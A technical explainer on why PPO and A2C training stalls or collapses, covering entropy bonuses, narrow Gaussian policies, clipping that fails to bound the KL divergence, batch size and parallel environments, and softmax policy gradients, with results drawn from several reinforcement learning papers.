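The entropy bonus lowers the agent's average reward. With the mean at 0, the expected reward is −σ². The entropy of a Gaussian is log σ plus a constant, so with a bonus of weight β the agent maximises β log σ − σ², which is highest at σ² = β/2. The bonus keeps σ away from zero, where the gradient explodes, but the resulting random actions reduce the average reward by β/2. Lowering β towards the end of training makes this reduction smaller but brings back the risk of an exploding gradient.

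The test exaggerates the danger in one respect, because Zhang and colleagues trained their network, which had one hidden layer of 10 units, with plain gradient descent instead of Adam. Adam adjusts for the size of recent gradients, so it would remove much of the growth in the table. However, a step of fixed size still covers more standard deviations as σ shrinks.

The gradient also depends on the advantages, which should shrink as the policy improves. In this task the exact advantage at μ = 0 is σ² − a². An action y standard deviations from the mean then contributes σy(1 − y²) to the gradient, which goes to zero as σ does. The gradient can therefore explode only if something keeps the estimated advantages large. Errors in the critic can do this, and so can advantage normalisation, which enlarges even tiny advantages. If this pattern appears in a real run, both are worth checking before changing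 the distribution.

Zhang and colleagues also found some evidence on a standard benchmark, InvertedDoublePendulum, where the agent balances two linked poles on a cart. PPO's gradients grew after about 500 rounds of updating, when its return began to oscillate. The timing fits their explanation but does not establish whether the gradient growth or the oscillation came first.

### Three small environments on which PPO fails

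In *Revisiting Design Choices in Proximal Policy Optimization*, Hsu, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2020) built three further tests, each with a single state. In every test, PPO collected 512 samples per rollout and trained on them for 10 epochs in minibatches of 32. The researchers set the learning rate to 0.1, over 300 times the usual 0.0003, to make the failures appear within a few rounds. They report similar failures at other learning rates and batch sizes.

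In one environment, the action is a single number that earns a reward of 1 between −1.0 and −0.8 and only random noise around zero elsewhere. The Gaussian policy quickly found this band and narrowed around it, but after about 10 rounds it drifted away and the reward dropped. When σ is small, one action from the tail of the distribution can produce an update large enough to move the policy out of the band. Outside the band, the rewards are only noise, and the narrow policy is unlikely to find the band again.

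This failure is easy to miss on standard robot benchmarks because they clip actions to a sensible range and their rewards mostly change smoothly with the action. Many PPO implementations also use one σ for all states, which makes σ shrink more slowly. Tasks that reward a robot only for inserting a cable or stacking a block lack these protections.

**Many discrete actions.** In one problem with 100 actions, 50 give a reward of 0, 49 give 0.5 and one gives 1, all with some noise. PPO settled on one of the 0.5 actions in about half of its runs. Lowering the learning rate to 0.001 reduced the failures to 15% of runs.

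Clipping does too little to separate the best action from the mediocre ones. At the start, when the policy picks all actions equally often, the average reward is 0.255, so the advantage is 0.745 for the best action and 0.245 for a mediocre one. Because both are positive, the objective increases as either action's probability rises, until that probability reaches 1 + ε times its old value. Whichever actions the agent happens to try first become more likely. A batch of 512 samples from the starting policy almost always includes the best action, but a minibatch of 32 includes it only 28% of the time. At a high learning rate, the first few steps can therefore favour mediocre actions before the best one has any influence.

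Hsu and colleagues replaced clipping with a penalty on the KL divergence. If the optimiser could solve the penalised problem exactly, the new policy would be

π_new(a) ∝ π_old(a) exp(Â(a)/β)

where β is now the weight of the penalty. With β = 1, each update raises the probability of the best action by a factor of e^0.5, or 1.65, relative to a mediocre one, and ten updates raise it by a factor of 148. In the experiments, this version found the best action in every run with up to 100 actions. With 1,000 actions it succeeded in about 30% of runs, and clipping in fewer than 10%. The penalty makes better use of the samples it gets, but it cannot reward an action that the agent never tries. Atari games have at most 18 actions, so they would not reveal this problem.

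**A worse peak close to the start.** The reward has two smooth peaks:

r(a) = 1.1 exp(−1.2(a + 2)²) + 0.9 exp(−0.9(a − 1)²)

The better peak is at −2 and the worse one is at +1. A Gaussian policy that started with μ = 0 and σ = 1 converged to the worse peak. More of its early actions land near that peak, so averaged over the starting distribution, the worse peak pulls the mean to the right with a gradient of 0.25, while the better peak pulls it to the left with 0.21. The mean would therefore start moving in the wrong direction even with unlimited data.

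The remedy for this case is a Beta distribution, which covers only a fixed interval and can start out almost uniform. The network outputs two shape parameters instead of a mean and a standard deviation. On the interval from −5 to 5, a Beta policy found the better peak. Beta policies also avoided the drift in the first test, because actions in the tails have less influence on the gradient. The KL penalty also helped in that test, by pulling the policy back after an excessive step, before the agent collected new data. But Hsu and colleagues note that a Beta policy would still miss a very narrow high peak next to a wide, slightly lower one.

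On eight MuJoCo tasks, with ten runs each, Beta policies did better than Gaussian ones on several and about as well on the others. On Humanoid, they doubled the return after a million steps. This may be because Humanoid accepts only forces between −0.4 and 0.4, and if the Gaussian starts with σ = 1, about 69% of its actions for each joint fall outside that range. The Beta distribution is therefore worth trying on any task with known limits on the actions. With Beta policies, the KL penalty matched or beat clipping on most tasks but did worse on Humanoid. The evidence for replacing clipping comes mainly from the small tests.

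### Which of these problems also affect A2C

Width affects any gradient step, so widening an A2C network will probably also require a lower learning rate. A2C has no clipping, but it takes only one step on each batch, so the policy has less opportunity to move far before the agent collects new data.

Zhang and colleagues name A2C among the methods that suffer from exploding gradients in narrow Gaussian policies. They say TRPO avoids the problem because it searches for an acceptable step size at each update. An A2C update can also move the policy out of a narrow band of reward. A KL penalty doesn't prevent this, because its gradient is zero when the new and old policies are identical, as they always are when A2C takes its single step. The remaining remedies are a lower learning rate, a minimum σ or another distribution.

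The problem of the nearby peak applies fully to A2C, since the calculation above uses the plain policy gradient, which A2C follows. It is less clear how A2C fares with many discrete actions. It has no ceiling that treats good and mediocre actions alike, and it gives the best action about three times the weight of a mediocre one, but it can still settle early on an action it has tried often. Hsu and colleagues tested only PPO, so their failure rates don't show how often this would happen with A2C.

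### Training larger networks

Tasks with image observations or many joints may need more than two layers of 64 units, but adding layers can also cause problems. In *Simple Policy Optimization*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024) made the policy network deeper without changing other settings, and PPO collapsed on most MuJoCo tasks, with probability ratios far outside the clipping interval. A different loss, which penalises the squared distance of each ratio from 1, worked better with the same networks.

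The gradient that reaches an early layer is a product with one factor for each later layer, so it can shrink or grow exponentially with depth. *Stable Gradients for Stable Learning at Scale in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Creus Castanyer, Obando-Ceron et al., 2025) argues that changing data make this worse. The researchers trained image classifiers of various depths, all of which fitted a fixed set of labels. When they reshuffled the labels from time to time, shallow networks partly recovered after each change, but deep ones did not, and their gradients shrank. Most of the paper's further diagnosis used PQN, an algorithm that learns action values.

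They then made three changes to PPO:

1. Layer normalisation rescales the values in each layer, separately for every input, to mean 0 and variance 1.
2. Skip connections feed the features extracted from the image directly into every later layer, which gives the gradient a short path back.
3. A Kronecker-factored optimiser replaces Adam. It estimates how strongly each combination of weights affects the output and takes smaller steps where the effect is large.

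On two Isaac Gym tasks, balancing a pole and walking on four legs, ordinary PPO collapsed as the network grew, while the modified version stayed stable at every depth and width tested. On Atari, the modified version beat ordinary PPO on 84% of the games, with a median improvement of 31%. The PPO results do not separate the effects of the three changes, but experiments with other algorithms suggest that the optimiser matters. Although the SimBa network design already has layer normalisation and skip connections, it got worse as it grew under AdamW, a variant of Adam, but improved with the new optimiser. The new optimiser needs more computation per step.

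*RN-D* (Bian, Feng and colleagues, 2026) changed both the network and the action distribution. It divided the range of each action dimension into 41 bins and had the policy choose a bin, as it would choose among discrete actions. For a constant return R, the expected squared gradient with respect to a Gaussian's mean is R²/σ² per action dimension, which is 10,000R² at σ = 0.01. For a choice among K bins, the corresponding figure for the network's raw outputs is at most R²(1 − 1/K). This comparison is loose because the two gradients refer to different parameters. During training on five MuJoCo tasks, however, the Gaussian policies did show much higher gradient variance, often by a factor of ten or more.

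The new policy network combined the bins with layer normalisation and skip connections, while the critic stayed the same. Over 20 tasks with five seeds each, the best alternative on each benchmark needed 1.3 to 1.9 times as many steps to reach the same performance. On StackCube, where a robot arm has to place one cube on another, the new network was the only version that succeeded reliably. On tasks without images, layer normalisation and skip connections helped even with Gaussian actions, and the bins helped even with an ordinary network.

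Most of the gain disappeared in a further test that kept the bins but used their average as the mean of a Gaussian, so the benefit comes from choosing among bins during training, not only from the shape of the output layer. Between 11 and 101 bins usually worked well, but very large numbers of bins often hurt performance. Widening the hidden layers from 64 to 512 units sped up learning on both tasks that Bian and colleagues tried, although the final return did not rise steadily with width.

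Layer normalisation may also make results more consistent between seeds. In one case study, *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* tested adding it to PPO's actor and critic, and separately tested rescaling the output of the last hidden layer to a fixed length. Each change either reduced variation between runs or raised performance, and combining them worked best. The same changes did not make SAC more consistent.

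Batch normalisation, which is common in image networks, is a dangerous substitute. In the experiments in *Mode-Dependent Rectification for Stable PPO Training* (2026), adding it to PPO made the reward collapse. Batch normalisation rescales values using the current minibatch's statistics during training, but uses running averages when the agent acts. The same weights therefore define two slightly different policies, and the probability ratios can differ from 1 before any update. Dropout, which switches off random units only during training, creates a similar mismatch. The paper proposes a correction that makes such layers usable, with results competitive with methods that avoid the problem. Layer normalisation needs no correction because it works the same way during training and when the agent acts.

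A larger network can train stably without scoring higher. *Scalable Maximum Entropy Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Policies via Adjoint Matching* (2026) describes a different algorithm, whose policy builds each action by gradually removing noise from a random start. The algorithm could train a much larger actor with all other hyperparameters unchanged, but enlarging the actor alone brought no large improvement. If PPO plateaus on a task with a dozen observations, two layers of 64 units are probably not what limits it, and enlarging the network could cause another failure.

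## Controlling how far each update moves the policy

PPO's clipping discourages large policy changes but doesn't prevent them. It is meant to keep the new policy inside a trust region, the neighbourhood of the old policy where the old policy's data are still a reliable guide. But the size of an update also depends on the learning rate, the optimiser, the number of epochs and the amount of data. When Henderson and colleagues enlarged PPO's policy network, the KL divergence of its updates rose more than 30-fold, although the clipping range stayed the same.

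### Why clipping does not set a limit

Every probability ratio is 1 after a rollout, so clipping does not affect the first gradient step. Engstrom and colleagues point out that the size of this step depends on the steepness of the objective and on the optimiser, not on ε.

That one step can already move the policy too far. In the wide network of the previous section, one Adam step could shift the mean action by 0.045, which is 0.45 standard deviations if the policy's standard deviation is 0.1. An action one standard deviation above the old mean becomes 1.42 times as likely, and an action two standard deviations above it becomes 2.2 times as likely. Both ratios exceed 1.2, the limit that clipping with ε = 0.2 is meant to impose.

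Once a ratio passes the limit, clipping stops that sample from pushing it further but does not bring it back. Beukman and colleagues found that PPO could learn even with ε = 0, and that many epochs could still help in that case. Values of ε smaller than the change in the ratio that one gradient step can cause all have much the same effect.

The Adam optimiser also keeps changing a weight after its gradient drops to zero, because it steps along a running average of past gradients. At the usual setting, this average keeps 90% of its value from one step to the next. If the weight had been moving steadily, its next steps are 0.9, 0.81, 0.73 and so on times the old step, which add up to nine more full steps. Most programs also keep the running average between rollouts, so the first step on a new batch partly follows gradients from the previous batch.

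The third reason is that the states share their weights, so updates for other samples can push a clipped ratio further out. Wang, He and colleagues (2019), in *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization*, state the exact condition. If L is the objective over the whole batch and sample t is already beyond its limit, then any sufficiently small gradient step moves its ratio ρₜ even further from 1 whenever

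(∇L · ∇ρₜ) Âₜ > 0

This condition holds when the overall gradient points in a direction that would also improve the clipped sample's objective if it were not clipped. When the researchers checked a million samples, the condition held for 25% to 45% of them, depending on the task.

A second theorem in the same paper shows that the KL divergence could be arbitrarily large even if clipping kept every ratio inside its interval, because each ratio depends only on the probability of the action the agent took. Suppose a state has three actions with probabilities 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, and the agent takes the first. An update that changes the probabilities to 0.5, 0.4999 and 0.0001 leaves the ratio at 1, but the KL divergence is 1.78, about 90 times the 0.02 that PPO's updates usually stay below. The divergence grows without bound as the last probability approaches zero. It can also grow without bound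 for a Gaussian policy that becomes narrower while its mean shifts to keep the density at the chosen action unchanged. The theorem doesn't establish how often such updates happen in practice.

### Measured ratios and divergences

Engstrom and colleagues recorded ratios and KL divergences while training well-tuned agents on Humanoid. The largest ratio in a batch was consistently above 1 + ε, in both PPO with all its implementation details and a version without them. But the mean KL divergence stayed well below 0.07, the cap they used for TRPO. Measurements on fresh data looked almost the same.

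The divergence rose throughout training without the implementation details, but with them it peaked about halfway and then fell. Both versions used the same clipped objective, so something else must have caused the difference. Learning-rate annealing is a plausible cause, since it shrinks the steps late in a run. The researchers suspect that this dependence on the optimiser is one reason PPO is so sensitive to the learning rate and momentum.

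Wang and colleagues measured more tasks and found ratios further above the limit of 1.2. The maximum ratio exceeded 4 on every task, and on Hopper, Reacher and Walker2d more than 30% of all ratios fell outside the interval. The maximum KL divergence grew during training. This is consistent with the results on Humanoid, because a few states can have very large divergences while the mean over all states remains small. A log of the mean alone would not show these large divergences.

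Clipping has a large effect on how far the policy moves, even though it sets no firm limit. When Wang and colleagues widened the clipping interval to ε = 0.6 or removed clipping, ratios and divergences grew much larger and training failed on every task. Engstrom and colleagues got good results without clipping, but they used much lower learning rates, so PPO apparently doesn't need clipping if something else keeps the steps small.

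The minimum in the objective also matters. It preserves the gradient when a bad action has become more likely, and PPO failed on all the MuJoCo tasks when Wang and colleagues removed it.

### Pulling the policy back

One remedy is to replace the flat part of the objective with a slope that leads back. For a positive advantage and a ratio above 1 + ε, Wang and colleagues replace the clipped ratio with

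−αρ + (1 + α)(1 + ε)

where α sets the strength of the pull. With α = 0.3, ε = 0.2 and an advantage of +2, the objective is 2.40 at a ratio of 1.2 and falls to 2.28 at a ratio of 1.4, so the sample now lowers the probability again. Their preferred version, Truly PPO, watches the KL divergence in each state instead of the ratio. Once the divergence passes a threshold, 0.03 on most tasks, it adds a penalty, but only for samples whose objective has improved.

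Over ten seeds, Truly PPO averaged 4,085 on Walker2d against 3,276 for PPO, and 3,264 against 2,849 on Hopper. The two methods scored similarly on Reacher, and PPO was slightly ahead on Swimmer. Truly PPO had its own settings for Humanoid, while PPO kept the standard ε = 0.2, so part of the gain may come from tuning.

Schulman and colleagues had already described a simpler control, which penalises the KL divergence and adjusts the penalty's weight β after every batch. β doubles if the measured divergence is more than 1.5 times its target and halves if the divergence is less than the target divided by 1.5. The code in OpenAI's guide to PPO has an even simpler safeguard, which stops gradient steps on a batch once the mean divergence passes a threshold.

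### What limits an A2C step

A2C takes one step per batch, without PPO's clipped objective. According to Huang and colleagues, the size of that step depends on the learning rate (0.0007), the RMSprop optimiser, and a cap of 0.5 on the gradient norm, which PPO also uses.

RMSprop divides each gradient by the square root of a running average of its square, an average that keeps 99% of its old value at each step. If a gradient is far larger than the ones before it, it makes up almost the whole average, and the quotient approaches 1/√0.01 = 10. A single step can therefore move a weight by at most ten times the learning rate, or 0.007 at a learning rate of 0.0007. Clipping the gradient norm first makes such jumps smaller, but it has little effect when all gradients are large, because RMSprop's divisor then shrinks in proportion.

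These limits apply to the weights, not the policy. Changing many weights by 0.007 at once can be harmless for a policy that is still nearly random but disastrous for a narrow Gaussian. *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023) describes how, after too large a step, the policy can stray into poor behaviour that then reinforces itself. PPO has the same weakness, but unlike A2C, it compares each new policy with the one that collected the data.

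An A2C update also uses less data than a PPO update. With 16 copies of the environment and five steps in each, A2C averages the gradient across 80 transitions, while PPO, with its settings for simulated robots, collects 2,048 transitions per copy.

### How noisy the updates are

Even 2,048 transitions give a poor estimate of the gradient. In *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) stopped PPO and TRPO at various points in training and estimated the current policy's gradient many times at each point. They compared the estimates by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles. They used ten million transitions to approximate the true gradient on Humanoid.

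Gradient estimates from about 2,000 transitions had low similarity to the true gradient and to one another. For some, the similarity to the true gradient was zero or negative. Similarity was lower on Humanoid than on Hopper and Walker2d, and it declined as training went on. The same was true of the steps the optimiser computed from these estimates. Yet the agents kept improving, so it must be enough for some progress that the estimates point weakly in the right direction on average.

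Suppose the gradient estimated from a batch of 2,000 transitions typically has a cosine similarity of 0.1 to the true gradient. If the errors are independent, the squared length of the noise is then about 99 times that of the true gradient. To reach a similarity of 0.7, the noise must shrink to the same length as the true gradient, which takes about 99 times as much data, or about 200,000 transitions.

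Performance declines during training partly because longer episodes leave fewer independent samples in each batch. A batch of 2,048 CartPole steps contains about 100 episodes if each lasts 20 steps, but only four if each lasts 500. The critic should reduce the resulting noise, but on Walker2d its predictions were off by about 50% from the true values, even though it fitted its training targets well. The critic still helped, since agents without any baseline received almost ten times less reward.

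Ilyas and colleagues also checked whether PPO's objective predicts the actual reward. Early in training on Humanoid, steps that raised the objective also raised the reward, but later such steps often lowered it. Using far more data for the update largely removed this mismatch for TRPO, but PPO's steps often still lowered the reward, so sampling noise is not the whole explanation.

### Each round as one noisy step

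Noise of this kind can cause a plateau. Beukman and colleagues treat PPO as two nested loops. The inner loop takes gradient steps on minibatches. The outer loop collects a batch, updates the policy and repeats, and they treat each round as one step of a noisy optimiser.

| | Inner loop | Outer loop |
|---|---|---|
| One step | a gradient step on a minibatch | a round of collecting data and updating |
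| What sets the step size | learning rate | clipping range and number of epochs |
| Source of noise | the minibatch differs from the whole batch | the batch differs from what the policy would experience on average |

A simple example shows what happens when a noisy optimiser takes large steps. To minimise x², gradient descent with step size η moves x against the gradient 2x. If each gradient has random noise ξ with standard deviation 1, the update is

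x ← x − η(2x + ξ) = (1 − 2η)x − ηξ

The distance to the minimum shrinks by the factor |1 − 2η| at each step, while the noise adds a variance of η². The two balance when the variance v of x satisfies v = (1 − 2η)²v + η², which gives

v = η / (4(1 − η))

| Step size η | Distance left after each step, without noise | Final spread of x | Typical move per step at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 80% | 1.5 | 2.8 |
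| 0.1 | 80% | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| 0.003 | 99.4% | 0.027 | 0.003 |

Step sizes of 0.9 and 0.1 approach the minimum equally fast, but with 0.9 the optimiser jumps from one side to the other and ends up nine times as far away on average. It then keeps moving about 2.8 per step without getting closer. The smallest step size gives the smallest final spread but reaches it very slowly. Starting from x = 10, the optimiser is still at about 1.6 after 300 steps.

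Larger batches can fix this kind of plateau, as smaller steps can, because averaging over n gradients divides the noise by √n. To reach a spread of 0.17 with η = 0.9, the noise has to be nine times smaller, which takes 81 times as much data per step.

### Changing only the regularisation

Beukman and colleagues tested whether PPO behaves like this by building 512 two-dimensional bodies that each have to move to a goal, then training one agent on all of them. They ran five seeds per setting. Each rollout batch held 524,288 transitions, from 2,048 parallel environments run for 256 steps each. The agent trained on each batch for eight epochs, with 32 minibatches per epoch.

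One study used PPO-EWMA to change the outer step size without changing anything else. In this variant of PPO, clipping compares the new policy with a moving average of recent policies instead of the policy that collected the batch. The average age of the policies in the moving average, counted in gradient steps, sets the strength of the regularisation, which pulls the policy towards its earlier behaviour. With an average age of only 8 steps, the policy can move away quickly, while at 4,096 steps it has to stay near where it was long ago. Ordinary PPO replaces the reference policy after every batch, so with 256 gradient steps per batch the reference's average age is 128.

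An age of 256 did best. At an age of 8, the success rate rose quickly and then plateaued well below the best runs. At 4,096, learning was too slow to finish in a billion transitions. During the plateau at age 8, the KL divergence between successive policies was high, and the gradients were large, whereas an agent stuck at a stationary point would have had small ones. The policy was changing a lot from round to round without improving, like the optimiser with η = 0.9.

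The strongest evidence comes from a test with saved agents. The researchers took an agent that had plateaued at an age of 16 and continued its training at 256, with nothing else changed. It started to improve at once and reached the same final success rate as agents trained at 256 from the beginning. When they reduced a good agent's age from 256 to 16, its success rate fell to the lower plateau. The network could still learn and the data still contained enough information to improve, so the plateau depended on the current step size rather than on damage from earlier training.

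Adjusting the learning rate did not have the same effect. With a reference age of 8, the researchers tried five learning rates from 0.00001 to 0.003, with and without annealing, and all of them did clearly worse than a reference age of 256. The best learning rate was roughly the same at every age. This matters in practice because people usually change the learning rate first when training stalls.

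The loops are not completely separate, though. In a later experiment on Kinetix, the space of physics puzzles, cutting the learning rate from 0.00005 to 0.00001 avoided an early plateau, but training was then so slow that the researchers could not run it long enough to match their best agents.

PPO-EWMA was mainly a tool for analysis. Changing ε in ordinary PPO had a similar effect. Large values led to early plateaus, and very small values slowed learning. More epochs also increased the outer step, and with weak regularisation they made plateaus more likely. Weak regularisation did much less harm with large batches than with small ones. All agents in that comparison received the same number of updates, so those with larger batches also saw more data.

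### Data per unit of policy change

Beukman and colleagues combine the two remedies, using more data and changing the policy less, in a ratio of data to divergence. This is the number of transitions in a batch divided by the KL divergence between the new policy and the one that collected the batch. For 2,048 transitions and a divergence of 0.02, the ratio is about 100,000. Doubling the data or halving the divergence doubles the ratio.

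They computed this ratio for many runs and compared the results after 100 million to 10 billion transitions. Runs with a low ratio plateaued early, while those with a high ratio learned slowly but kept improving. The best ratio therefore rose with the length of training, just as the smallest step size works best in the x² example if there is enough time.

Settings tuned in short runs can thus be wrong for long ones. A search that stops every trial after 100 million transitions will favour large steps, and training with the settings it selects may plateau if it continues to ten billion. The ratio also explains why the usual rule of keeping the divergence below 0.02 cannot rule out this problem. A divergence of 0.02 is much riskier after 500 transitions than after 500,000. There is no universal target, because the noise differs between environments and grows during training.

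### Adding parallel environments

Running more copies of the environment raises the ratio in two ways. Each batch contains more data, and if the minibatch size stays the same, PPO takes more gradient steps before it replaces the reference policy. The policy then moves less per transition.

The extra data have to go somewhere, and Beukman and colleagues compared three ways of dividing them:

- more minibatches of the same size, with the same learning rate
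- larger minibatches with the same learning rate
- larger minibatches with a learning rate that grows with the square root of their size.

On the 512 bodies, with 64 to 16,384 copies, keeping the minibatch size fixed and adding more minibatches worked most reliably. For example, going from 2,048 copies to 16,384 increases the batch from 524,288 transitions to about 4.2 million and the number of minibatches per epoch from 32 to 256. The inner loop is unchanged except that it runs longer. This is slower than using larger minibatches, which graphics processors handle more efficiently.

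The rule made a large difference on five hard Isaac Gym tasks, in which simulated robot hands and arms manipulate objects. Singla, Agarwal and Pathak had used these tasks to show that their method, SAPG, scaled better than PPO, with 24,576 parallel environments and minibatches of 98,304 transitions. Beukman and colleagues took the same code, changed the minibatch size back to Isaac Gym's default of 16,384 and trained for ten billion transitions. Both PPO and SAPG improved considerably, and the gap between them narrowed, so part of SAPG's published advantage had come from a minibatch size that suited PPO badly.

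The smaller minibatches also mean six times as many gradient steps. On the robot arm tasks, each batch has 393,216 transitions and PPO makes two passes, so it takes 48 steps instead of 8. The earlier agents may have trained too little on each batch, much as PPO on Hopper never found a good policy when it used the whole batch for every step. The program also adjusts its learning rate when the KL divergence passes a threshold, so the learning rate may have differed between the two versions.

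### A million environments

The largest test trained agents in Kinetix on randomly generated levels, with a curriculum that favours levels they solve about half the time. The existing configuration, with 2,048 parallel environments, stagnated after about five billion transitions, and its success rate began to fall with further training.

Beukman and colleagues increased the number of environments to 1,048,576, spread over 128 GPUs. The agents kept improving up to a trillion transitions and ended up performing far better than those trained with the old configuration. The gain was largest on the most complex levels, while 65,536 environments seemed to be enough on the simplest ones. At 256 steps per environment, collecting a trillion transitions takes only about 3,700 rounds of collecting and updating. The old configuration stagnated after about 9,500 rounds, so it was not held back by too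 few updates.

The researchers' own rule called for 16,384 minibatches per epoch in this run, but the code could not handle that many, so they used 1,024 minibatches, each 16 times the original size, and multiplied the learning rate by four. A version with 8,192 smaller minibatches learned slightly more from the same data but took much longer. A version with the original 32 minibatches did significantly worse, even with a million environments.

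The million-environment run also searched through more levels when choosing what to train on. To check whether this explained the gain, the researchers gave the larger search to an agent with 8,192 environments, but it still plateaued. Strengthening the regularisation with PPO-EWMA did delay the plateau at 8,192 environments. This supports the step-size explanation, since the agent with PPO-EWMA got no additional data per batch.

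### Where this explanation applies

All the main experiments used dense rewards, where small changes in behaviour lead to small changes in reward. Beukman and colleagues say that tasks with rare rewards need separate study. If an agent has never reached a reward, its gradient estimates contain only noise, so making them more precise will not help.

The main tests also covered families of tasks rather than single tasks. A success rate averaged over 512 bodies can stay flat because updates that help some bodies harm others. On a single level, this conflict exists only between states. In Kinetix, nearly every parallel environment contains a different level, so a million of them add variety as well as reduce noise. On one level with a fixed start, additional copies add less variety, particularly if they all start at the same moment. The closest evidence for a single task is a preliminary result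 on Shadow Hand, in which a simulated hand turns an object. Final reward rose as the number of environments increased from 8,192 to 24,576 and 65,536.

Mayor, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) provide better evidence for individual environments in *The Impact of On-Policy Parallelized Data Collection on Deep Reinforcement Learning Networks*. They trained PPO separately on each of ten Atari games for 100 million steps, with five seeds. In one comparison, they collected batches of 1,024 transitions from either 8 copies of the game running for 128 steps or 128 copies running for 8 steps. The second arrangement scored higher over the ten games. Enlarging the batch improved the score whether they added copies or lengthened the rollouts, but adding copies helped more.

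Mayor and colleagues, like Beukman and colleagues, found that larger batches help. But they also found an effect at a fixed batch size, which the ratio of data to divergence does not capture because the amount of data was the same. They attribute this effect to more varied data, since 128 separate copies cover more of the game than consecutive steps of one copy, which look much alike. Their measurements of the visited states support this explanation, and they found similar gains on two Procgen games and three Isaac Gym tasks.

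Short rollouts make advantage estimates rely more on the critic. With γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95, about 61% of the weight in a full advantage estimate lies more than eight steps ahead, and an eight-step rollout cuts this part off. Eight-step rollouts worked on these games, but they could fail on a task with long delays between actions and rewards, or with a poor critic. Adding environment copies while keeping the rollout length is safer than shortening rollouts to add copies.

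Mayor and colleagues also tested data reuse. Raising the number of epochs from four to eight lowered the score, and doubling the number of environments fully restored it. This is consistent with a noisy outer step, because more epochs move the policy further on the same data and a larger batch makes those data more reliable. After doubling the environments, they found no significant benefit from changing the learning rate. Their code, CleanRL, fixes the number of minibatches by default, so the minibatches probably doubled in size, contrary to the rule from the larger experiments. Increasing the minibatch size from 256 to 512 transitions may be harmless even though increasing it from 16,384 to 98,304 is not.

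Their scores are averages over the middle half of the runs on ten games, so they do not show whether more environments make failed seeds rarer on any one game.

### Testing a run that has stopped improving

The experiment with saved agents is easy to repeat on a plateaued run. The KL divergence between successive policies is the first thing to check. If it is close to zero, the policy has almost stopped changing, possibly because the learning rate has been annealed or the policy has become nearly deterministic. If it is large while the return is flat, the outer step may be too big.

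In that case, one can load the last saved agent, together with the state of its optimiser, and continue it in three ways:

1. Leave all settings unchanged, as a control.
2. Reduce ε from 0.2 to 0.05, or halve the number of epochs.
3. Collect four times as much data per batch, with minibatches of the same size.

The learning rate should be the same in all three and not close to zero. If the hardware can't run more environments in parallel, a program can run the existing ones for several rollouts and store the data before updating. Beukman and colleagues note that this exactly reproduces the effect of more environments, though it takes more memory and time.

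If the second or third continuation improves and the control does not, the steps were too large given the noise. A few seeds of each are enough if the difference is as clear as it was on the 512 bodies. If no continuation improves, smaller steps probably won't help, and the agent may never have encountered the better rewards.

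## Checking whether the environment itself blocks learning

An agent cannot learn from a reward it never receives. BabyAI is a set of grid worlds in which an agent follows short written instructions. Demonstrated solutions to its PutNextLocal level take 13 steps on average. Srinivasan, Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues (2019), in *Automated curriculum generation for Policy Gradients from Demonstrations*, started an agent close to the goal and had it move at random. It reached the goal in 26.5% of attempts from one step away, 1.8% from three steps away and 0.01% from five. PPO solved this level from the normal start after 80 million frames, but never solved three levels with longer solutions.

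### How a small probability weakens the gradient

With discrete actions, the policy network outputs a number θ for each action, called its logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

π(a) = exp(θₐ) / Σ_b exp(θ_b)

Take a task with a single state and two actions, where the better action earns Δ more than the other and has probability π. The expected reward is the worse action's reward plus πΔ. The derivative of π with respect to the better action's logit is π(1 − π), so the gradient is

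π(1 − π) Δ

| Probability of the better action | Gradient, as a share of Δ | Chance that 100 samples miss the action |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | practically zero |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.003% |
| 0.01 | 0.0099 | 37% |
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 90% |

At π = 0.01, even the exact gradient is 25 times smaller than at π = 0.5. An agent that learns from samples also gets no evidence about the better action in 37% of its batches of 100.

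In longer tasks, these probabilities multiply. If a reward requires ten correct choices in a row and the policy makes each with probability 0.5, about one episode in a thousand succeeds. If training on other rewards lowers each probability to 0.1, the rate falls to one in ten billion.

### Why a policy stays near the wrong action

Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, proved that the plain policy gradient does reach the best policy in the end. After t updates on a single-state task, with rewards between 0 and 1, the expected reward is at most

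1 / (c² t)

below the optimum, where c is the lowest probability that the best action has at any point in training. If c is 0.001, this guarantee says nothing for the first million updates. If all K actions start out equally likely, the limit is 5K²/t.

The proof assumes exact gradients and a separate logit for every action in every state, instead of a network that shares weights between states. For tasks with several states, it also assumes that training episodes can start in any state. PPO and A2C usually meet none of these conditions.

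An example with three actions shows how much the starting policy matters. The actions earn 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. Each logit moves at a rate proportional to the action's probability times its advantage. Suppose the policy starts with probabilities of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.94. The average reward is then 0.149, and the rates for the two good actions are

0.01 × (1.0 − 0.149) = 0.009 and 0.05 × (0.9 − 0.149) = 0.038

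The second-best action gains more than four times as fast because the policy picks it more often. The policy moves towards it and takes more than 7,000 updates to move away. When Mei and colleagues swapped the first two probabilities, the policy was close to the optimum after 100 updates.

The worst action helps keep the policy there, as Mei and Osband (2026) explain in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*. Once the policy nearly always picks the second-best action, occasionally trying the worst one pulls the average reward below 0.9. The second-best action then has a positive advantage, and its logit rises at almost the full rate because it is so likely. In this example, the best action's logit starts to catch up only when that action is at least four times as likely as the worst.

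Mei and Osband reduce the weight of actions that are both rare and worse than average. From the same bad start, their method escaped much faster. For a limiting version that ignores all worse-than-average actions, they proved that escape time grows only logarithmically with how unlikely the best action is at the start. The proof again needs separate logits for each state, and they give a counterexample where states share weights and the method gets stuck. With a neural network on a simple image task, the method still recovered from bad starts faster than the plain policy gradient.

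Training can also be slow when the policy starts out uniform. *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2021) constructs a chain of states with at most three actions each. The values of later states depend on what the policy does in earlier ones, so the policy has to learn the states in order. Learning a state takes at least roughly as many updates as the state two places before it took, raised to the power 1.5. Ignoring constants, if the first state takes 1,000 updates, the third takes at least about 32,000, the fifth 5.6 million and the seventh 13 billion.

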